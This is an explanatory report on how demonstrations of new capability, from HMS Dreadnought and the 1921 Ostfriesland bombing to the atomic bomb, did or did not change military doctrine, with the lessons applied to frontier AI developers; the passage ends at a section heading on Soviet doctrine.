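# How demonstrations of AI capability change the strategy of developers and states

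## What a capability shock is and how to tell whether it changed strategy

A capability shock is a demonstration that a technology can do something that existing plans assumed it could not yet do. The demonstration may be a rocket launch, a weapons test, a battle, a match against a human champion, a product release or a published evaluation of an AI model. Whether it is a shock depends on whose plans are considered, so the same event can be a shock to one government but not to another that expected it. The usual example is the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Commentators have compared many AI systems to Sputnik since 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go.

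Such events reliably produce speeches, but it is much less clear that they change what governments and companies do. In the October 1973 war, Egyptian infantry used guided missiles against Israeli tanks with great success, and many commentators declared the tank finished. By the mid-1970s, as Biddle recounts in *Military Power*, it was popularly considered obsolete, like horse cavalry and the battleship. Armies kept building tanks throughout this period, and after the American M1 came through the 1991 Gulf War with almost no casualties, admirers called it invincible.

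Doctrine is an armed force's official account of how it will fight, and it guides training, equipment and planning. The US Defense Department calls it "authoritative" but leaves room for judgment (quoted in Suzanne Nielsen, *An Army Transformed*, Strategic Studies Institute, 2010). The French army's commitment to a defensive line between the world wars was a doctrine. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), for example, sorts experts into "doctrines" by their predictions about where the technology leads. Strategy is how a state or firm matches its means to its aims against rivals. For example, a company's decision to give its models away to win customers from a competitor is a strategy, but not a doctrine in the military sense.

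Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but was far behind the frontier a few years later. In this report, a developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek, not a programmer who builds on them.

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, helps explain why some people react to AI demonstrations with more alarm than any single product seems to deserve. In the "dominance" view that Amadori and colleagues describe, AI that can do AI research would widen a small lead until nobody could close it, and the leader could then build weapons that neutralise everyone else's defences. Experts dispute whether AI could confer such a lead, but a government that believes it could will treat a rival's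 new model very differently from one that expects AI to spread the way electricity did.

### Four levels of response

Responses to a shock fall into four levels of increasing depth.

| Level | Evidence in a state | Evidence in a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | Speeches, hearings, communiqués | Blog posts, interviews, open letters |
| Money | Appropriations and contracts that depart from the earlier budget | Computing power, staff and capital moved from one purpose to another |
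| Organisation | New commands or agencies, new career paths, transfers of authority | New teams and reporting lines, a different set of people who can stop a release |
| Doctrine or strategy | New manuals, with training, exercises and war plans to match | Different rules on what to train and whom to give it to, kept when they cost revenue |

Statements alone are weak evidence that strategy has changed. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Horowitz (2018) opens *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* with this remark, and then examines how far American investment in military AI matched American rhetoric about it. Even when leaders mean what they say, their militaries may not change. President Kennedy made counterinsurgency, the fighting of guerrillas, a personal priority for the US Army, but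 Nielsen notes that the army failed to move in that direction in any meaningful sense.

Spending is better evidence of a change in strategy, provided it departs from the existing budget. Even then, the money can go towards new technology that is used in the old way. Germany and Britain both paid for radar, for example. Germany had an early technical lead between the wars, but it fitted radar into its existing air defences as a substitute for human observers. Britain was behind in some technical respects, but it reorganised its air defences into a centrally directed network built around radar, which helped it win the Battle of Britain.

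Doctrine counts as a deep change because it is supposed to commit everything else. Nielsen warns against watching it alone, however, because an army cannot carry out a new doctrine without suitable training, personnel policies, units and equipment. A manual with none of these behind it should rank closer to a speech. Hoffman and Garrett, in *A Break in the Clouds* (2024), similarly argue that an institution has learned a lesson only once it has changed its practice, by which they mean its doctrine, organisation or materiel.

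*Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) cites research by Sergio Catignani on the British army in Afghanistan, which raised the possibility that when units adapt very well in the field, the institution is under less pressure to learn. Similarly, a company whose engineers adopt a rival's technique within days may leave its strategy unchanged.

The closest thing developers have to a field manual is a published policy on dangerous capabilities, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Amadori and colleagues cite as a voluntary commitment with red lines around biological and cyber weapons. Such a policy is only a statement until the company follows it even when that hurts its business, for example by delaying a launch or refusing a customer. It then becomes evidence of strategy.

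Deep change is also slow. Among the successful American peacetime innovations that Nielsen lists, amphibious warfare took from 1905 to 1940, carrier aviation from 1918 to 1943, and helicopter mobility from 1944 to 1965. If an AI demonstration in the spring of 2026 has produced no new doctrine by December, that is very weak evidence that it will not lead to deep change. If a deep change does follow within weeks, most likely somebody had already planned it.

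### Tracing a change to its cause

A change that comes after a demonstration need not come from it. Four questions help to separate the two:

- What had the state or firm planned before the demonstration?
- What changed afterwards, at which level, and when?
- Do internal documents name the demonstration as the reason?
- Which rival explanations remain, meaning causes other than the demonstration that could account for the same change?

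The most important evidence is what the developer or state planned before the demonstration, because without it any programme that was going ahead anyway looks like a reaction. Timing is weaker evidence than it seems, especially for AI. Amadori and colleagues describe an industry that releases frontier models every few months, and at that pace almost any decision will follow some demonstration by a few weeks.

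Internal documents are better evidence than public ones because officials who want money or votes have every reason to cite a frightening event in public. But even in internal documents, people use a shock to argue for what they already wanted. American naval officers did this after the Battle of Tsushima in May 1905, in which the Japanese fleet destroyed a Russian one, in a debate that Hoffman and Garrett trace. Commander Bradley Fiske, who had been stressing superior gunnery and fire direction, found both confirmed. William Sims, who was promoting new methods of fire control, found support for those. The strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who preferred many fast-firing guns to a few big slow ones, concluded that a multitude of shells had won the day. In a memorandum, any of these men would have given Tsushima as his reason. Researchers can address this problem by checking what the writer was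 asking for the year before. If the demonstration made him reverse his position, his memorandum is much stronger evidence.

Common rival explanations for a change in strategy include a trend already under way, an election, a budget dispute and a war elsewhere. Emulation is the one most easily confused with shock. Griffin, summarising work by Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, lists three possible sources of military change: leaders who reshape their organisation's culture, external shocks, and emulation of other professional forces. An army that copies a successful foreign one may be acting on years of observation, even if the latest battle prompted the decision.

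The US Army after the October 1973 war in the Middle East is a good test case. General William DePuy, the first head of its Training and Doctrine Command, studied the war's tank losses and concluded that the battlefield had become far more lethal. The army adopted the active defense doctrine later in the 1970s and replaced it with AirLand Battle in the early 1980s. The army's strategy therefore changed at the deepest level, the timing fits, and a senior officer cited the war.

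The army had set up DePuy's command in July 1973, three months before the war, and was already turning from Vietnam back towards a possible war in Europe. Richard Nixon had promised an all-volunteer force in his 1968 campaign, for reasons that were more electoral than military, and Nielsen ranks that decision among the most important influences on the reforms. She concludes that the content of the reforms came mainly from within the army. The 1973 war probably supplied arguments for a reform that was coming anyway, and some of its substance. That is a real effect, but much smaller than the sequence of war followed by new doctrine would suggest.

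For AI companies, the documents are mostly unavailable. Military archives tend to open after some decades, but a private firm's records may stay closed unless a lawsuit or leak exposes some of them. Judgments about developers therefore rely on their earlier public commitments and on actions that required a sacrifice, and they deserve less confidence than judgments about cases such as the interwar navies.

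### The demonstrations nobody remembers

People remember Sputnik because so much followed it. Shocks become famous because of their consequences, so anyone who studies only the famous ones will overestimate how often shocks change strategy. As a hypothetical example, suppose that fifty demonstrations in a century surprised military planners and five of them led to new doctrine. The true rate is one in ten, but a historian who has heard of only those five will conclude that every such surprise led to new doctrine.

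The other forty-five left few records, but some survive. Lieutenant Commander Newton McCully, the US Navy's observer on the Russian side in 1904 and 1905, wrote a report on what he had learned. Hoffman and Garrett judge it thoughtful but found minimal evidence that anyone consulted it for seven decades. The same war showed the importance of training to fight at night, a lesson that almost no one but the Japanese took seriously. More recently, the US military did not fund production of the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously. Horowitz attributes this to bureaucratic resistance.

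One way to check whether a technology itself changed strategy is to compare organisations that had the same technology and used it differently, as with the two radar programmes. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it was the world's best operator of battleships, it saw the carrier mainly as a way to get spotter planes to them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. If the technology alone had driven this change, the British should have been the first to make it.

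### Posen, Rosen and Horowitz

Scholars have spent four decades on the question of why armed forces change at all, and three of their theories give usefully different predictions about the aftermath of a shock. (M. Taylor Fravel built another on the history of China's armed forces.)

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen expects armed forces to stagnate if left alone, because officers have careers invested in existing arrangements and large organisations try to avoid uncertainty. Doctrine changes when the balance of power shifts and worried civilian leaders intervene. They seldom know enough to rewrite a doctrine themselves, so they draw on the expertise of a competing service or of "mavericks", rebels inside the force. Posen tested organisation theory and balance of power theory against interwar France, Britain and Germany, and found balance of power theory more useful.

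On this account, a demonstration should change doctrine only where politicians read it as a threat, and the documents should show ministers giving orders, dissenters suddenly gaining favour and generals stalling. Posen allows that soldiers may also learn unprompted from their own wars or those of client states, which would cover DePuy's interest in Israel's tanks. Kennedy's experience is harder for the theory to explain, because he was determined to change the army and it hardly changed.

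In a company, the board, the large investors and, outside the company, the government take the place of the civilians who oversee the military. Managers would carry on as before until one of these overseers became alarmed about a competitor or a legal liability, bypassed the managers and turned to an employee who had been warning about the problem for years. The analogy is weakest at developers whose founders still run them, because the founder is both overseer and manager.

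Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), disagrees about who brings about change. He uses the word innovation only for large changes, in which a main combat arm, such as the infantry, alters the way it fights or a service creates a new arm. In peacetime this happens when respected senior officers with traditional credentials develop a new "theory of victory" and then create a path to high rank for younger specialists in the new way of war. Mavericks fail because, by definition, they lack the standing to promote anyone. Rosen also doubts that armies learn much from disaster. Failure may simply lead to more failure, since an army can lose without learning what to do instead. *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), subtitled "Was Rosen Wrong?", is the most recent challenge to his claim that major innovation happens mainly in peacetime.

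If Rosen is right, a single demonstration should change little on its own, and a researcher should read promotion lists before speeches. The order of events also helps distinguish his account from Posen's. Ministers' letters that come before the generals' memoranda support Posen, and the reverse supports Rosen. At a developer, the equivalent of the promotion list is the record of who gets promoted. If a company announces after an alarming evaluation that security now comes first, but its security researchers still never reach the posts where people decide on releases, Rosen would expect the new priority to fade. A company could open a new career path in much less than a generation, because it can quickly hire senior specialists from outside, while an army has to develop its generals from lieutenants.

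Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), asks who adopts a new way of fighting once it exists. An innovation reaches what he calls its "demonstration point" when a first mover's action makes its full potential reasonably well known, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. A capability shock also requires that somebody had planned on the opposite. Other states may then adopt the innovation, try to counter it, seek allies or stay neutral, and their choice depends heavily on two requirements. The financial requirement is chiefly the cost per unit, and the burden is lower where the technology also has civilian uses. The organisational requirement is the capacity to change recruiting, training and operations. Horowitz estimates an armed force's capacity from how broadly it defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and its age, which he counts from the last change of regime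 or major defeat.

An innovation can require a lot of money but little reorganisation, or the reverse. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, while carrier warfare requires a lot of both. Suicide bombing is cheap but organisationally hard, which in Horowitz's view is why older, successful groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it and al-Qaeda did. Expensive innovations tend to strengthen the powers that already lead, while cheap ones threaten them, and innovations that require heavy reorganisation give the first mover a longer head start. How states counter an innovation matters as much as whether they copy it. Albert Chavez, reviewing *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, quotes Horowitz's finding that most countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles to carriers of their own, a change of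 strategy that someone looking only for new carriers would have missed.

In his 2018 article, Horowitz applied the theory to AI. Commercial demand should speed the technology's spread and high computing costs should slow it, but much also depends on whose work it disrupts. He rates Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to analyse drone video, among the easier applications to adopt because it threatened no high-status job. Uncrewed aircraft were harder to introduce in an air force dominated by fighter pilots.

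The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of Horowitz objects that he never properly defines organisational capacity, which invites the circular argument that a state had the capacity because it succeeded. It also cites North Korea, which has one of the world's poorest economies but wanted nuclear weapons badly enough to get them. Anyone who applies Horowitz's theory to a new case should therefore estimate capacity before looking at the outcome, and should ask separately how much the state or firm wanted the capability.

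For a developer, the financial requirement is mostly chips and people, and a well-funded one can meet it quickly. How much it must reorganise depends on how it defines its purpose. If its business is selling every new model to the public as soon as the model is ready, holding one back disrupts more of its staff and income than buying another data centre would. Horowitz's reasoning suggests that after a shock, a developer will change its spending first and its release policy late, if at all.

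It is harder to guess how flexible such companies are, because their age and size suggest different answers. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics of Horowitz's work on terrorist groups argued that an organisation's size is a better sign of rigidity than its age. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so their age suggests that they can reorganise easily, but their growing size suggests that this will get harder as they hire.

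## HMS Dreadnought in 1906 and the bombing of battleships in 1921

HMS Dreadnought joined the British fleet in December 1906 and made every earlier battleship second-rate, including those of Britain, which had the most. In July 1921 American aircraft sank a former German battleship off Virginia, and many people concluded that the battleship was finished. Other navies copied Dreadnought within a few years, but the US Navy had no full doctrine for fighting with aircraft carriers until 1943 or 1944. The usual explanation, that admirals welcome a weapon that suits their idea of a battle fleet and resist one that does not, is partly right but gives the admirals of 1921 too little credit.

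### A ship that made Britain's own fleet old

A typical battleship of 1900 carried four heavy guns and a dozen or more medium ones. Dreadnought carried ten 12-inch guns and 27 small ones for driving off torpedo boats. Gunners at long range correct their aim by watching where their shells splash, and when guns of several sizes fire together, it is hard to tell which size made which splash. Using heavy guns of a single size removed that problem. Dreadnought was also the first big warship with turbine engines, which drove it at 21 knots, about three knots faster than most battleships of the day.

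The ideas behind Dreadnought were already public. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti had argued in print for a battleship with only big guns. In March 1905, seven months before Portsmouth dockyard laid Dreadnought's keel, the US Congress authorised the two ships that became the first American battleships of this type. Britain stood out for its speed. Portsmouth finished the ship in about fourteen months, helped by stockpiled steel and by gun mountings meant for two other battleships, while the American South Carolina took more than three years.

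Britain broke with its usual policy by going first. *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) explains that the late Victorian navy deliberately built conservative designs in batches and let others innovate. British yards built so much faster and more cheaply than their competitors that Britain could usually field its own version of a good idea before the country that thought of it. By 1905 Britain had a decent argument for dropping this policy. If the Americans were going to build such ships anyway, Britain's older battleships would lose value whatever Britain did, and the fastest builder had the most to gain from starting early.

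That explains the timing, but historians disagree about why Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became the navy's professional head in 1904, wanted the ship. Arthur Marder, whose five-volume history began to appear in 1961, argued that Fisher modernised a drifting navy in time to meet Germany, mainly through Dreadnought. Jon Sumida (1989) emphasised money instead, arguing that Britain could no longer afford enough up-to-date ships of every type to protect all its interests, and that Fisher was looking for a cheaper way to do it.

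Nicholas Lambert (1999) added submarines to this account. He argued that Fisher meant to guard the British coast with submarines and torpedo craft, and to protect the empire and its trade with squadrons of battle cruisers, fast ships with battleship guns and thin armour. Under this plan, the traditional battle fleet would have largely disappeared. Ross, a retired Royal Navy officer, accepts this reading. He points out that Fisher doubted, in both private and official letters, whether heavy ships could still operate in waters full of torpedoes. These doubts are hard to reconcile with the view that Fisher wanted to build a better battle fleet. Matthew Seligmann has since argued that the Admiralty was worried about Germany earlier than Sumida and Lambert allow, so part of Marder's case may still be right.

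Whatever Fisher intended, the battle cruiser plan failed. Its targets were the fast French and Russian cruisers that threatened British trade, but by 1905 France was moving towards Britain and Japan had destroyed much of the Russian fleet. Germany had no network of overseas bases from which to raid commerce. The plan also depended on hitting enemy ships from beyond the range of their guns, and the instruments needed for this arrived late. The Admiralty attached the battle cruisers to the battle fleet as a fast wing, where they had to face battleships, and three of them blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Ross thinks Fisher's team made one concrete mistake in offering a sceptical Admiralty the familiar alternative of a better battleship.

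### Germany's answer and the scare of 1909

A German law of 1900 already provided for 38 battleships, and designers under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy's building programme, had been sketching ships with more heavy guns. After Dreadnought, Tirpitz delayed new battleships until the design was ready, and a German shipyard laid the keel of the country's first dreadnought, the Nassau, in July 1907.

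Germany's naval law of 1906 paid for larger ships and added six large cruisers. Germany also began widening the Kiel Canal, which let its fleet pass between the Baltic and the North Sea without going round Denmark, because the canal was too small for the new ships. That work lasted until June 1914. A 1908 law cut the service life of a battleship from 25 years to 20, so replacements came due sooner and German yards could start four big ships a year until 1911.

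Only part of this was a response to Dreadnought. The six cruisers were an old request that the Reichstag had refused in 1900. The size of the ships and the cost of the canal did follow from the British example, and Germany put a great deal of money and engineering into its response. But Tirpitz's strategy did not change. He still wanted a fleet strong enough to make Britain hesitate to fight it.

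The Admiralty came to regret that, if only dreadnoughts counted, Britain's lead had to be counted almost from zero. In the winter of 1908 ministers began to fear that Germany was secretly collecting guns and armour so that it could build ahead of its published schedule. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, wanted six new ships in 1909, his colleagues offered four, and a press campaign demanded eight with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait". McKenna warned Parliament in March that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The government eventually ordered all eight ships, though Germany turned out to have only nine dreadnoughts that spring.

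After the rush to finish Dreadnought, British yards usually took two years or a little more to build a similar ship, and German yards took between two and three. When war broke out in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service and Germany had 17. Phillip Karber, in his foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023), notes that Britain won the competition but war came anyway. The competition was expensive, and Ross argues that only the war saved Britain from financial exhaustion.

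### The sinking of the Ostfriesland

The German dreadnought Ostfriesland, begun in 1908, was a product of that race. The United States received it after the war on condition that it be put out of use, and the US Navy decided to test bombs on it.

Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell had commanded American combat aircraft in France and wanted an independent air force like Britain's. He told Congress in 1920 that aircraft could sink any battleship in existence. He was also thinking about funding. According to Air Force Magazine's *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008), an article that strongly favours Mitchell, the Army and Navy both wanted the job of coastal defence because a large share of shrinking military funds went with it.

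In late 1920 the Navy set off explosives on the old battleship Indiana. The officer in charge, Captain William Leahy, reported that bombs were unlikely to destroy a modern battleship or even put one out of action. Josephus Daniels, the Navy Secretary, offered to stand bareheaded on the deck of any ship that Mitchell tried to bomb.

The Navy wanted to learn what each type of bomb did to a hull, so it planned to start with small bombs, work up to large ones and send inspectors aboard in between. Mitchell, for the Army, wanted to sink the ship. The best record of what followed is *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921), by Captain Alfred Johnson, the naval officer who directed the air operations. He reported that on 20 July 1921 Navy and Army aircraft dropped 52 bombs of up to 600 pounds and scored 13 hits, which did little serious damage. Bombs that fell beside the ship did more. By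 morning the stern had sunk three feet, and there was water in the engine and boiler rooms.

On 21 July the Army dropped five 1,000-pound bombs on the Ostfriesland, three of which hit without causing vital damage. Mitchell's crews then returned with 2,000-pound bombs and orders to aim for the water close to the ship. A bomb that explodes on an open deck loses much of its force to the air, but if it explodes underwater near the hull, the water carries the force to the ship's side, as with a mine. Johnson and Mitchell had worked this out beforehand, after a small practice bomb fell near a minesweeper and damaged the machinery inside it. None of the seven 2,000-pound bombs hit the Ostfriesland, but three fell close enough to tear the hull, and the ship sank 22 minutes after the first bomb fell.

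Naval officers soon said that the test had proved little. According to *Bombs and Battleships* (Press, 1921), a New Zealand newspaper report, they insisted that it showed only what everybody already knew, and that in war the ship would have survived almost unharmed. Leahy's report makes the first claim hard to believe. Officers who worked with aircraft had expected the result, but for Leahy, Daniels and those who agreed with them it was a capability shock in the full sense.

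The second claim was much better supported. The official observers themselves listed the test conditions: the ship lay at anchor with nobody aboard to pump out water or patch holes, no guns or fighters defended it, a line of destroyers marked the way to the target, the weather was good, and the bombers flew low. A crew might well have controlled the flooding on the first night. The observers still concluded that the airplane was a powerful weapon, because aircraft had sunk every ship they attacked with live bombs.

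A more realistic trial had taken place on 29 June and attracted much less attention. The old battleship Iowa zigzagged slowly under radio control somewhere off the coast, and naval seaplanes had to find it and attack with dummy bombs from 4,000 feet, twice the height used in the other tests. They found it in about two hours. Two of the 80 bombs hit. Johnson reasonably objected that near misses could also sink a ship, and he calculated that 15 of the bombs would have hit a target as large as the Ostfriesland. The results were still poor against a slow ship that was not shooting back. Mitchell had declined to take part because the bombs were not live.

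The Joint Army and Navy Board, the two services' senior planning body, published its findings on 19 August over General John Pershing's signature. It concluded that the battleship was still "the backbone of the fleet" and that aircraft had added to its dangers without making it obsolete. The board also found that the bombs had overcome the ships' protection, but warned that darkness and fog would hamper aircraft searching for targets, according to JFK+50's *Do Not Prove the Battleship Is Obsolete* (2021), a summary of press coverage from the time. A cable in the New Zealand Times' *Battleship Supreme* (1921) adds that the board considered the development of the air services essential.

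### A bureau that came first

Congress created the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics nine days before the Ostfriesland sank, so the sinking cannot have caused it. Section 8 of *An Act Making Appropriations for the Naval Service* (1921) established the bureau, and the act became law on 12 July. Air Force Magazine dates the bureau to 10 August, after the sinking, and presents it as part of what naval aviators gained from Mitchell's success. But 10 August is only the date of the Navy's order setting out the bureau's duties.

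Mitchell's campaign might be part of the reason the Navy got an aviation bureau. In August 1919 Admiral William Benson, the Chief of Naval Operations, had broken up the Navy's aviation division and scattered its work among other offices. Mitchell then made speeches for two years, and the press published embarrassing photographs of the damaged Indiana. In February 1921 the House Committee on Naval Affairs held hearings on both carriers and a united air service. A strong aviation bureau was an obvious way for the Navy to avoid losing its aircraft to a separate air force. President Warren Harding had already sided with the two services in April. His message, printed as *President Harding Outlines Policies*, called aviation "inseparable from either the army or the navy".

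The bureau was a real organisational change. Its chief had to qualify as a pilot or observer within a year, and only flying officers could command flying units, which gave ambitious officers a reason to fly. In Rosen's theory, such career paths matter more than any demonstration. But the act provided only $13.4 million for aviation, compared with $90 million for warships already under construction.

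Section 9 of the same act requested that Harding invite Britain and Japan to a conference on reducing their naval programmes. The resulting Washington Treaty of 1922 did far more to stop battleship building than Mitchell had, as Johnson, by then a retired vice admiral, pointed out in 1959 in *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*. The treaty obliged the United States to scrap most of the battleships and battle cruisers it was building, but let the Navy finish two of the battle cruisers, a type Fisher had failed to establish in Britain, as aircraft carriers. They became the Lexington and the Saratoga, the first large American carriers.

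### From the fleet exercises to Task Force 58

The first American carrier, the small Langley, was a converted coal ship that entered service in 1922 under a plan approved in 1919. For some years the Navy used it mainly to learn how to land aircraft on a deck. In 1925 the Navy's General Board still called the battleship "the element of ultimate force in the fleet".

Bombing improved quickly, however. In October 1926 naval fighters dived almost vertically from 12,000 feet on ships leaving harbour and surprised the fleet, even though it knew exactly when they would come. In a gunnery competition later that year, one squadron hit a target of 100 by 45 feet with 19 of 45 small bombs. The bombs were too light to hurt a battleship, but the squadron was far more accurate than the attack on the Iowa, in which two of 80 bombs hit.

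The large carriers then demonstrated their abilities in the fleet problems, the Navy's big annual exercises. In 1929 the Saratoga left the main force and launched a mock raid on the Panama Canal that achieved complete surprise. Aircraft from the Lexington carried out a mock attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932. *War on the Waves* (Jones, Haley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the official evaluations focused on operational faults and treated the strategic implications cautiously. The exercises did reveal faults, since umpires ruled that the Saratoga was itself lost later on the day of its raid. In 1939 Admiral Ernest King, himself an aviator, still advised against using carriers for sustained strikes and warned that they were vulnerable while launching and recovering aircraft.

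On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor and put the American battle line out of action, which made the carrier the U.S. Navy's main offensive weapon by default. Three days later Japanese naval aircraft sank the British capital ships Prince of Wales and Repulse off Malaya. The ships had no fighter cover, but they were at sea, fully manned and firing back, so their loss removed most of the U.S. Navy's objections to the 1921 test.

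The Americans still had to learn how to fight with carriers. At Midway in June 1942 they won a decisive victory, although their squadrons attacked without proper coordination. In the fighting around Guadalcanal later that year, carriers operated alone or in loose pairs and could not reliably control their fighters, and the Navy lost the Wasp and the Hornet. The captain of the badly damaged Enterprise wrote, "What is urgently needed is a sound doctrine."

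This internal document gives the reason for a change that followed. Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman drafted principles for handling several carriers together. Admiral King's staff circulated analyses of the 1942 battles in March 1943, and in the middle of that year the Pacific Fleet issued common instructions that let ships move between groups without retraining. By early 1944 Task Force 58 was sending continuous waves of aircraft from many carriers against Japanese bases across the central Pacific. Jones and colleagues warn against reading this as steady progress from the early exercises. Individual commanders started the reforms, often by memorandum, and the wider organisation adopted them later.

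### Prejudice or sound judgment?

The idea that navies accept what fits their picture of a battle fleet explains some of this. The best evidence is how the Admiralty treated Fisher's two kinds of ship, because the navy, the admiral and the shipyards were the same for both. Dreadnought fitted the battle line and was used as a battleship should be, but the Admiralty forced the battle cruiser, which did not fit, into a role for which its armour was too thin. There is another explanation for this, since the enemy Fisher had designed the battle cruisers to hunt had disappeared by the time they were ready.

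The limits of aviation in 1921 complicate this explanation in the case of the bomber. Johnson explained that October that a bomb needs speed to pierce an armoured deck, and that it gains speed by falling from a height. A 1,000-pound bomb dropped from 4,000 feet reached about 500 feet per second. To approach its maximum of 1,100, it would have had to fall from thirty or forty thousand feet, far higher than a loaded bomber could fly. None of the direct hits in the trials went through an armoured deck. The General Board was still using a version of this argument in 1925, when Time reported its view that bombers high enough to be safe from guns would seldom hit, and that bombs dropped from lower down would not penetrate. The board's further claim that near misses posed no serious danger to modern ships was less convincing.

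Range was a bigger difficulty. Bombers from shore could threaten ships out to perhaps 200 miles, but the Navy expected to fight for control of distant oceans. Only the lightest aircraft could land on a carrier, and they could not lift a bomb heavy enough to damage a battleship. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1925) who thought aircraft much inferior to the battle fleet argued that carriers existed to fix this "fatal lack of radius of action". Conservatives who doubted Mitchell could therefore still want carriers. In 1925 a board under the Chief of Naval Operations spent most of its report defending the battleship, but it also recommended that the Navy build carriers up to the treaty limit.

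Copying Dreadnought was also much easier than developing carrier warfare. A navy could order a similar ship from a shipyard and man it with the sailors it already had. Germany had a strong reason to hurry, because its rival Britain was building such ships nearby. Carrier warfare required new engines, arresting gear, bombsights and pilots, and then years of practice in using them together. No foreign navy in 1921 could bomb the American fleet in mid-ocean, so the U.S. Navy had time to develop carrier warfare.

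The Navy fought hardest against Mitchell's plan to take away its aircraft. Johnson, who was hardly neutral, insisted in 1959 that this had been the real quarrel, and later events partly support him. Britain had an early lead in carriers, but it merged its naval aviation into the Royal Air Force in 1918 and fell behind the American and Japanese navies, which kept control of their own aircraft. Johnson also noted that high-level bombing of the sort Mitchell had demonstrated worked badly against moving ships in the Second World War. Dive bombers and torpedo planes did most of the damage. The trials had not included torpedoes, although Mitchell had asked for them.

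The charge of prejudice is stronger for the 1930s. By then dive bombers could hit a ship and carriers could take them across an ocean, yet the US Navy still treated carriers mainly as support for the battle line. In its defense, it owned only a few carriers, their losses in 1942 showed that they were fragile, and the way carriers fought in 1944 depended on radar and radios that nobody had in 1932. But Japan put its large carriers under a single command in April 1941 and sent six of them against Pearl Harbor that December, with no radar aboard. The US Navy could have tried something similar before the war, and its attachment to the battle line is probably one reason it did not. Japan is an imperfect comparison, though, because its admirals were still planning for a decisive battle between battleships and had just finished building the largest one in the world.

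## The atomic bomb and the Soviet and American responses, 1945 to 1955

In August 1945 American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each. Nobody could object that the test had been too easy, as naval officers had after the Ostfriesland sank. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, but his armed forces kept his 1942 theory of war until after he died in 1953. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, yet its planners went on preparing for a long war much like the last one.

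### What Stalin knew before Hiroshima

In July 1941 a British committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that a bomb would need only about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. A Soviet agent got the report to Moscow by October, but nobody acted on it. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explains that the German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb that might be ready in three years would not help. He adds that Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and much of Soviet intelligence, suspected that the British had planted the information.

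Stalin authorised a research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov soon took charge of it. During the war the project had about twenty physicists and a small staff, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, later sent Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria still asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff.

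Soviet agents also reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on 10 July, with an expected force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The test took place on 16 July, and the explosion was about four times as powerful as the agents had reported. Stalin therefore knew a great deal about the bomb, but Hiroshima still shocked him. Holloway has found no document showing that Stalin knew the Americans planned to use the bomb on Japan, and thinks the scale of the destruction surprised him. Stalin had been preparing to attack the Japanese in Manchuria, and he now brought the date forward by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could claim the territory his allies had promised him.

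According to three Soviet memoirs, Stalin said at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the Soviet bomb project must go faster. He may therefore have decided on a bigger effort after the American test but before Hiroshima. That would date the shock about two weeks earlier, but the American bomb would still be its cause.

### The crash programme

On 20 August 1945 Stalin signed a decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that created a nine-man Special Committee under Beria, with Kurchatov among its members. The decree set up a directorate to run the laboratories and factories, gave it a separate line in the state budget, and forbade other organisations to interfere with its work or even ask about it. It also gave Beria control of all foreign spying on atomic bombs. The decree does not mention Hiroshima, but few policy changes are as easy to trace to a demonstration, because the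 request for 400 people shows what the leadership had been planning three months earlier.

According to Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov, lead scientist* (1946), Stalin told him in January 1946 to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for cheap ways of doing things, and promised the scientists country houses and cars. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the west of the country. By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the bomb project in some way. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, and more than 200,000 worked in construction.

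Uranium was the worst bottleneck, because in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. Kurchatov estimated that the hundred tons of uranium oxide his colleagues found in a German town saved a year on the first experimental reactor. To save more time, the scientists copied a design they knew would work. The USSR Council of Ministers' resolution *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (June 1946) called for an analogue of the American plutonium bomb.

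The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, twenty months after the government's target date, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an Irish Times review of his latest book, reports his estimate that espionage saved only one or two years. Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without it.

### Why doctrine stood still

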